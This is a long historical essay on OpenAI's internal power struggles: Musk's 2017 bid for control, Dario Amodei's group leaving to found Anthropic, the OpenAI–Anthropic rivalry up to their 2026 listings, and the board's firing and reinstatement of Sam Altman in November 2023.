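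Musk also had an ordinary commercial argument. He was OpenAI's largest donor and expected to supply most of the new money, and major funders usually get control of a young company. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he also said that he had suffered in the past from not having full control and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. When his co-founders asked what would happen to his control after his death, he said that perhaps it should pass to his children. In court, Altman called this moment "hair-raising." By Altman's account, Musk also said he had not thought about it much, so the answer may have been idle, but it still mattered that he had no better one.

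On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The founders called this kind of company a "B-corp".

### "Honest Thoughts"

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September, the day after they had considered making a final commitment, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they were willing to give up shares and make themselves easy to dismiss, but that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world if the project succeeded. Musk had told them he did not want to control AGI, but he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated the job.

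The goal of OpenAI, they continued, was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning one person's sole control of AGI. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Their argument works even if Musk's intentions were good, because it concerns what the structure allows.

Sutskever and Brockman also rejected an argument Musk had evidently made, that their greatest power was their ability to leave. This is reasonable in an ordinary start-up, because losing two key founders can sink the company. But they thought this power would fail when they most needed it, since a company close to AGI would matter far more than any individual and could carry on without them.

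They praised Altman for standing up to Musk when they had been ready to drop the question of control. But they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They also faulted themselves for letting the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions.

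Musk answered nine minutes later. "This is the final straw," he wrote. He told them they could do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Within the hour, he also withdrew his earlier offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" but did not address the questions about himself. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, found their messages childish at times, and wanted ten days away to think.

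Musk testified that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. He had some reason to feel this way, since Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the email that they had hidden their concerns from him. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had used his promises of money to bully the others and had stopped his quarterly donations in the middle of the talks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to an OpenAI post quoted by Electrek (2024), Hoffman then covered the salaries. Musk says he stopped donating because he had begun to suspect that the others were swindling him. The missed payments alone don't show whether he felt cheated or wanted to force a decision, since either could have led him to stop.

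### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers call a diary. In September 2017 he called that moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy their ability to choose and "the economics". By the time Musk's lawyer questioned him about this in May 2026, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

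Brockman's entries from November 2017 are more damaging. By then he and Altman had told Musk, through Zilis, that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed it three months later "then it was a lie". He wanted Musk out, and expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He thought converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

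Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as saying there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances". OpenAI answers that "committed" referred to particular terms. In October Musk had asked for two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. The two men never accepted these terms because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then start a company. OpenAI adds that Musk knew their preference, and that the same notes record Sutskever's feeling that it would be morally wrong to push Musk out. Brockman told the court that a conversion without Musk would have served the mission, "but it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*.

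The sentence about a lie helps Brockman more than Musk's lawyers acknowledged, because someone planning to deceive does not usually refuse to make the false promise. The sentence about honesty hurts him, because Musk could "correctly" complain that they had hidden their continued wish for a company only if he did not already know about it. On 31 January 2018, 12 weeks after that entry, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. That statement was no guarantee, but it would have reassured a donor far more than the diary. Brockman's interest in money was less of a secret, since he and Sutskever had admitted it in "Honest Thoughts".

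Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. They cited notes of a September 2017 call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", and the judge repeated the point in her ruling. In the longer notes that OpenAI published, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to a company that was still essentially philanthropic. He also said the nonprofit should continue "in some form", which is roughly the arrangement OpenAI has now.

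### Tesla and Musk's exit

According to OpenAI, a few weeks after the talks failed, Musk called the failure a happy accident and began arguing that OpenAI should join Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's leaders briefly considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018. By the end of the month he had rejected it, and OpenAI's leaders had become less enthusiastic too.

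Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the most detailed case for Tesla. Musk had hired him away to Tesla in 2017, after OpenAI staff had spent time helping with Tesla's self-driving software. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, a small sum for Alphabet, which had earned about $20 billion. He argued that OpenAI could not compete with that, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. He suggested that Tesla could be OpenAI's "cash cow" once it sold fully self-driving cars, perhaps in two or three years. Musk forwarded this as "exactly right", though he thought that even Tesla had only a small chance against Google. Karpathy wrote the phrase "cash cow", although the judge's ruling attributes the proposal to Musk.

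Karpathy could see no other way to reach Google's scale within a decade. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI 18 months later.

OpenAI's leaders rejected a merger with Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in September that Tesla had a duty to make money for its shareholders, and a merger would also have given Musk much of the control they had just refused him. Musk left the board in February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he told the staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the billions they needed and said that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In December 2018 he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions a year immediately. He kept paying for OpenAI's office until 2020.

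In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its nonprofit board, that could take investors' money but limited their returns. Altman became its chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces his rise to that position back to the 2017 fight for control.

### Did the founders' argument hold up?

The founders started OpenAI to spread power over AI and to reach AGI before Google, two aims that did not fit together well. In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI. A laboratory that mainly wants to spread power can publish everything and accept second place, but trying to win takes money and creates reasons to keep secrets. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever told the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AGI came closer,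 and Musk replied, "Yup."

It is fair to call the events of 2017 a power struggle among people who had set out to prevent one person's control and then disagreed over which of them should have it. To their credit, Sutskever and Brockman noticed the contradiction, put it in writing and turned down their largest donor because of it. But they also had something to gain by refusing. Zilis had suggested that each of them get a stake only slightly larger than a tenth of Musk's, and Brockman listed the economics among his objections in his diary.

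Their argument also applied to Altman. If nobody should have a path to sole control, a chief executive whose motives they did not understand needed firm limits. OpenAI relied on its nonprofit board, which could dismiss him. This was a stronger check than any in Musk's proposal, provided that the directors were willing to dismiss him and could make the dismissal last.

Musk's co-founders refused to give him control of OpenAI, but in 2023 he founded xAI, which he does control. In March 2016, Brockman had defended having several such laboratories, writing that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep one bad actor in check. His argument supports having competitors to Google, but it doesn't support OpenAI getting far ahead of the others, which the founders spent most of 2017 trying to fund.

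## The departure of Dario Amodei's group and the rivalry with OpenAI

In the three years after Musk left OpenAI's board, Dario Amodei, who led much of the laboratory's research, came to believe that Altman should not run it. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. Seven of the group founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's closest rival and went public first. People on both sides agree that safety was one reason for the split, but they dispute how much a struggle over power and credit also contributed.

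### Quarrels before the break

In 2016 Amodei, a biophysicist by training, was working on AI at Google. He shared a house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Daniela, an executive at Stripe, and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky, who ran an effective altruist philanthropy. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited. Hagey, Altman's biographer, reconstructed what followed from interviews with employees of both companies for a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. The article begins with an argument in the house early in 2016. Brockman thought AI developers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman later decided that this was the basic difference between the two companies, although Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on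 the dangers of AI.

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page memo called "Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that machine intelligence depends mostly on scale, according to Znews's summary of Roose's book. He also set out how he thought people could develop such systems safely. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still holds that hypothesis and that the memo was not specifically about language models. He also recalled that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out when he wrote it. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so he has probably misremembered either the year or the order of events.

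The memo made the question of who ran OpenAI more urgent, because if scale decides who builds AGI first, the honesty of the best-funded laboratory's chief executive matters a great deal. Amodei also did more than most to show that he was right. He led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and helped to write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave OpenAI its best argument for seeking the large sums that later worried him.

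Amodei's first serious doubts concerned Brockman. In the autumn of 2017, an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw a way to raise funds and proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning. OpenAI's leaders discussed the idea only briefly, but Amodei was still telling colleagues about it three years later.

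After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told both men they could remove him as chief executive if they thought he was doing a bad job. Brockman has since called this an informal and "purely altruistic" offer, and Altman denies that he made it in exchange for the title. The offer gave Brockman and Sutskever the last word, which Amodei had wanted to prevent, though it did not strictly contradict Altman's promise to Amodei, because they could have the power to dismiss Altman without managing anyone.

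Other quarrels had little to do with safety. Amodei was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. Amodei refused to let Brockman work on the language models, and told a staff meeting that Alec Radford, the researcher who had laid the groundwork for them, did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Amodei would become vice president of research and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

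### The promise to stop competing

Amodei says he began drafting a charter for OpenAI in early 2018 because he could not tell what its mission statement committed it to. OpenAI published the charter that April. Its most unusual clause, which staff called "merge and assist", committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

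The clause addressed a real problem, which is that two laboratories close to AGI each have a reason to skip safety tests that would let the other get ahead. If one has promised to join the other, the leader can take its time. But the promise would have reassured only a rival that believed it. OpenAI would have decided whether the rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI, and no outsider could have forced it to keep the promise.

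Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion in 2019, led to a dispute over the clause. Amodei led the safety team and had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman accepted the demands. In June, as the deal was about to close, Amodei found that a new provision let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he later recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and had another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

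A company investing $1 billion would normally want a veto over mergers, and Microsoft had no reason to finance a laboratory that might merge with Google. The provision still left OpenAI free to stop its own AGI work or lend its researchers to a rival, so 80% seems too high. The alleged denial is more troubling than the veto. If Amodei remembers it correctly, Altman either did not know an important term of his largest deal or hoped that Amodei had not read it. In the *Gods and Demons* chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao writes that Amodei came to see such conduct as a danger to humanity, not just the usual manoeuvring of a Silicon Valley executive.

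### Amodei's notes and the alleged coup

Amodei kept notes for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked them private. He concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." He also wrote that when he asked Brockman what he wanted, Brockman answered "money and power". Brockman disputes this. Sutskever later compiled his own memos about Altman for OpenAI's board. Amodei's notes are part of a collection of more than 200 pages of documents related to him, including emails and memos, that colleagues passed around Silicon Valley before journalists described it in April 2026.

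In his notes, Amodei recorded a long series of small deceptions, most of which an outsider could excuse individually. No single page proves a grave one. He wrote the notes near the time of the events, which makes them better evidence than an interview given in 2026. But he was also competing with the people he described, and because he documented his boss's faults for years, he may well have expected to need the notes later.

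The worst scene came a few months after the truce of November 2019. According to To Vima, Altman summoned Dario and Daniela Amodei and accused them of scheming against him by urging staff to complain about him to the board. The notes use the word "coup". Altman said he had heard this from another senior executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Altman has responded that he remembers it somewhat differently and that he accused them only of "political behavior".

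Hagey's article and the notes agree on nearly every step, although some of Hagey's sources may have drawn on the same memories. Even if the Amodeis encouraged complaints, it is hard to call that a coup, because OpenAI's board existed partly to supervise its chief executive and would struggle to do so without hearing staff complaints.

By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked his executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown the review to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and Brockman offered to withdraw it.

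### Kaplan's suggestion and the departures

In 2020 Amodei began meeting colleagues privately to tell them what had disturbed him, including the idea of selling AGI to governments and statements about the talks with Microsoft that he considered misleading. He considered moving to DeepMind, whose safety research he admired. According to Znews, Roose credits Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, with suggesting that they instead start a company with the people at OpenAI who shared their views on safety.

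Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Those terms would have made him almost independent of Altman. He probably wanted both to protect safety research from a chief executive he did not trust and to have a bigger job. Amodei gave distrust and dishonesty as his reasons in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, summarised in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

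In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote another long memo, about two kinds of AI company. A "market" company such as OpenAI hopes to improve the world by selling useful products. A "public-good" company studies the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic began as a research laboratory without a product and had about 160 employees in 2023. By November 2026 it had 5,300 and was one of the fastest-growing businesses in history.

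### Family, donors and the first investors

Karnofsky connected several of these people. He had founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He married Daniela Amodei in 2017, and Brockman recruited her to OpenAI the next year. One of the directors who supervised Altman was therefore married to one of Altman's managers and was the brother-in-law of another. The accounts contain no accusation that Karnofsky misused his seat, but these family ties help explain why Altman worried about what the Amodeis were telling the board.

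Wealthy people who worried about AI risk also supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt also invested. Altman had proposed Moskovitz as one of OpenAI's five governors in 2015, and Schmidt had attended DeepMind's oversight meeting at SpaceX that year.

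Anthropic's most awkward early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He credited effective altruism with persuading him to get rich so he could give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. FTX had acquired roughly 8% of Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold shares in 2024 for a reported $884 million. Even if later funding rounds had diluted the original stake to about 2%, it would have been worth about $30 billion when Anthropic went public.

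Hao gives the effective altruism movement a larger role than investor. Funding for AI safety research connected with the movement passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double its earlier average, and online forums urged followers to take jobs at the leading laboratories. Many of those who did joined Anthropic, and others filled the gaps its founders had left at OpenAI. Hao is scathing about the movement and calls its culture cultlike, but her account of the recruits is more useful than that label because it explains how a new company found so many researchers who already shared its founders' fears.

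Larger companies soon supplied far more money. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it only if Anthropic reaches agreed targets, and Google has also invested billions. The first investors' donations and share purchases could not have paid for the computers that Amodei's theory required.

### How each company hurried the other

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back to do safety research. OpenAI had several similar projects, and some of its leaders considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to produce one as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later.

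The June 2026 Reuters investigation behind this account, which Republic World published as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, relied on four people familiar with the matter. Both companies declined to comment on their chief executives' rivalry. If the four people are right, the rumours brought the launch forward by about four months. OpenAI would have released something similar anyway, so the rivalry mainly explains the timing of the boom. Still, the story is uncomfortable for Anthropic, because withholding Claude did not slow the race, and Claude's existence alone was enough to make a competitor hurry.

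Each company then copied what worked for the other. Late in 2024, after seeing OpenAI succeed with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, Amodei moved researchers to them. A year later Anthropic released a strong update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more staff and money into its own tool, Codex. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026), Anthropic cut off their access in August 2025, saying that its terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI said that testing rivals' models was standard practice and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's.

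The rivalry became more public in 2026. Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads in which a chatbot interrupted personal advice to sell something, and promised never to put advertising in Claude, while OpenAI was about to introduce it in ChatGPT. Altman called Anthropic's ads deceptive. Brockman shared a colleague's post contrasting OpenAI's optimism with Anthropic's negativity, and added that the companies had fundamentally different outlooks, Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later, at a summit in India, the prime minister asked the executives on stage to join hands, but Altman and Amodei refused to hold each other's.

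The two companies also fought over how to count revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a cost. On a similar sale through Microsoft, OpenAI would deduct Microsoft's share and report $80. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic answered that it sells the service itself, that the cloud companies only distribute it, and that its method follows established rules. The dispute mattered because both companies were preparing to go public, and the first to list could influence how investors measured the second.

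Many advisers expected OpenAI to go public before Anthropic. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman had told his finance chief, who doubted that OpenAI could be ready so soon, to solve the problem or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Its value reached about $2 trillion on the first day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's listing in 2027.

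OpenAI and Anthropic are more alike than their hostility can make them seem. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that they are not always far apart in ideas or in business, but that Anthropic is more willing to fight in public. Both believe in scaling and think AGI may be dangerous, and both sell subscriptions to pay for the next model.

### Two readings of Amodei

Amodei has compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. He has also likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that know their product is harmful. According to To Vima, Anthropic staff say its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative". A critic can reasonably ask whether such warnings are sincere or meant as advertising.

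Amodei thinks that careful people must build dangerous AI before worse people do. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, Roose traces this position to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and is Amodei's scientific hero. Szilard first tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. When that failed, he urged the US government to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could. Roose calls Amodei's position "a genuine and sincere argument" but declines to endorse it.

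The rest of Szilard's life makes the comparison less comfortable. He had helped start the bomb project because he feared Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first heard and refused detailed terms of surrender. He had no say in the decision, and the US government dropped two bombs within weeks. Szilard also assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and he never ran a company that earned billions from the invention.

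In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the company's history a parable "of hubris presenting itself as morality". He points out that the seven founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion each at the first trading price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with an average of more than $5 billion each. The pledge is strong evidence against plain greed, but weak evidence about whether they want influence.

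Many of Amodei's positions fit both readings. He called for limits on chip exports to China, as Big Technology (2025) reported. Szilard might have done the same, but the limits also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. The decision was prudent, and it was also excellent publicity. Decisions that hurt the company's business are better evidence for judging between the two readings. Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer chatbots by withholding Claude in 2022, and it put a $200 million contract at risk by refusing to loosen its limits on military use.

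In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. It had made that promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined those levels. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. The company argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that dangerous capabilities had proved harder to measure than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

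The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 a pause would have cost far more. Amodei had accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's charter when investors' money weakened a promise to stop competing. Seven years later his own company withdrew its promise to pause, for reasons Altman could have given in 2019. Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change, whereas Amodei says he had to find Microsoft's veto in the contract himself.

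Amodei is probably sincere, but his sincerity matters less than Roose's account might suggest. By Szilard's reasoning, a careful builder should keep going as long as a worse one might win, and a company that wants to grow can always find a worse one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as saying that it will not slow down unilaterally and will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Both statements can be true only if safety work never takes Anthropic much longer than its rivals are willing to wait.

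## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Amodei's group left OpenAI because they did not trust Altman, and three years later the nonprofit board acted on similar doubts. Four directors dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. They had the legal authority to do so, but they faced financial pressure, staff loyalty to Altman and his powerful friends. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats.

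### What the board could do

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains how the charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the companies beneath it. The charity owned a small company that managed both a partnership, in which staff and outsiders held their stakes, and an operating company, of which Microsoft owned 49%. Investors in the partnership had agreed in writing that the charity's purpose came before profit and that their returns would be capped. OpenAI advised investors in the operating company to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had put in about $13 billion but had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

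The directors owed their legal duties to the charity and its purpose, which was to build AGI that benefits humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive if they concluded that they could not supervise him, without having to prove a crime or even a bad business decision.

Six people sat on the board. Altman, Brockman (its chairman) and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent directors, who held no shares according to OpenAI (2023): Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The board had previously had nine members. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever, but three of these allies left and nobody replaced them. Four votes were therefore just enough to remove Altman,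 whereas the old board would have needed five.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### What the directors had heard

Toner and McCauley had doubts about Altman well before they saw Sutskever's evidence. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users adapt the model to particular tasks and one that made it a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without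 completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefings.

The board also had no advance notice of ChatGPT. Toner told an interviewer in May 2024 that the directors had learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She later testified that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Altman also had not told the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund. He said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

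None of these omissions led to a known security crisis, and a busy chief executive will forget some things. But outside directors depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them, and each omission made it harder for them to object.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had different complaints, and she gave Altman a written list of them in September 2022. She wrote that "constant panic" produced chaos and that her teams faced constant pressure to change priorities. She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her later testimony that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman responded to Murati's criticism by bringing the head of human resources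 to their private meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

Sutskever documented such complaints for the independent directors. After he had spoken to them, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents with his own commentary. Some of the images were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid leaving a trace on company devices. He wrote a memo on Brockman and a 52-page memo on Altman, which began with a list of habits and put "lying" first. He sent both memos as disappearing messages. He did not show them to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his future, he would "just find a way to make them disappear".

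The main weakness of the memos was that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, saying she heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also wrote that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, again on Murati's word and without asking Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he had not checked, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

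The most disputed safety approval concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. According to the memo, Altman told Murati that the model did not need to go before the safety panel, and cited the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati asked Kwon, who wrote back that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Kwon's message is good evidence that Altman misreported or at least misunderstood him. It does not establish that Altman kept an unsafe model from review, and Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed it. OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal".

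Sutskever also had grievances. Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, that they could direct OpenAI's research, and the confusion wasted months of work. In 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or with the team said it actually received 1 to 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Leike wrote to directors that OpenAI had been "going off the rails on its mission".

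Mowshowitz thinks another episode was enough by itself to justify firing Altman. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. Altman then told him that McCauley also wanted Toner out. According to Hagey, McCauley had said nothing of the kind. If so, Altman was misleading one director about another to remove a third, which would have damaged the board's ability to supervise him far more than a forgotten briefing. The lie would also have been risky, because the directors could check it by talking to one another.

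### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. The next day Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call and read him a short statement. The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned.

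Microsoft learned of the firing moments before it was announced. Satya Nadella tried to find out what Altman had done and got no clear answer. He spoke to Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and OpenAI investor, who called people to check for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found no evidence of either. The calls hurt the board without Hoffman having to argue for anyone, because once he had ruled out the usual reasons for a sudden dismissal, investors had little reason to trust directors who would not give another.

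Within hours, Josh Kushner's investment firm, Thrive Capital, paused an investment in OpenAI that it had been about to complete. The deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so they had few other chances to sell. Thrive suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, which gave these employees a financial reason to want him back.

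Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The investor Ron Conway worked his contacts and called for a public-relations offensive. He later told the Washington Post that a "rogue board" had mistreated Altman. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, passed criticism of the directors to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Chris Lehane, a crisis communications specialist, urged Altman to campaign on social media and blamed the dismissal on effective altruists. Altman says he spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone.

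The directors hardly answered, partly on legal advice and partly to protect their source. According to a passage of Hagey's book quoted in Reece (2025), they felt they could not reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They had also, by this account, counted on her to calm the staff, but she helped to lead the revolt.

Murati's text messages make it hard to say when she changed sides, or whether she thought she had. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from Sunday evening. She told him that things were going "very bad" and that the directors had taken her through their reasons, and she hoped Nadella could undo the decision. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make its decision look legitimate,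 and that Murati did not see how much this depended on her. Murati also had reason to fear retaliation. A person with knowledge of the conversation said Altman told her that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and that of others who had acted against him. Altman does not recall saying this. Murati has since said that everything she told the board was accurate.

On Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He remembered that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, that Toner was the most supportive of the directors, and that he was "very unhappy about it". Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

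On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and that any OpenAI employee could join them. Courthouse News reported that Nadella testified he also wanted to keep the two men from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for much of its core AI development. According to GeekWire, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

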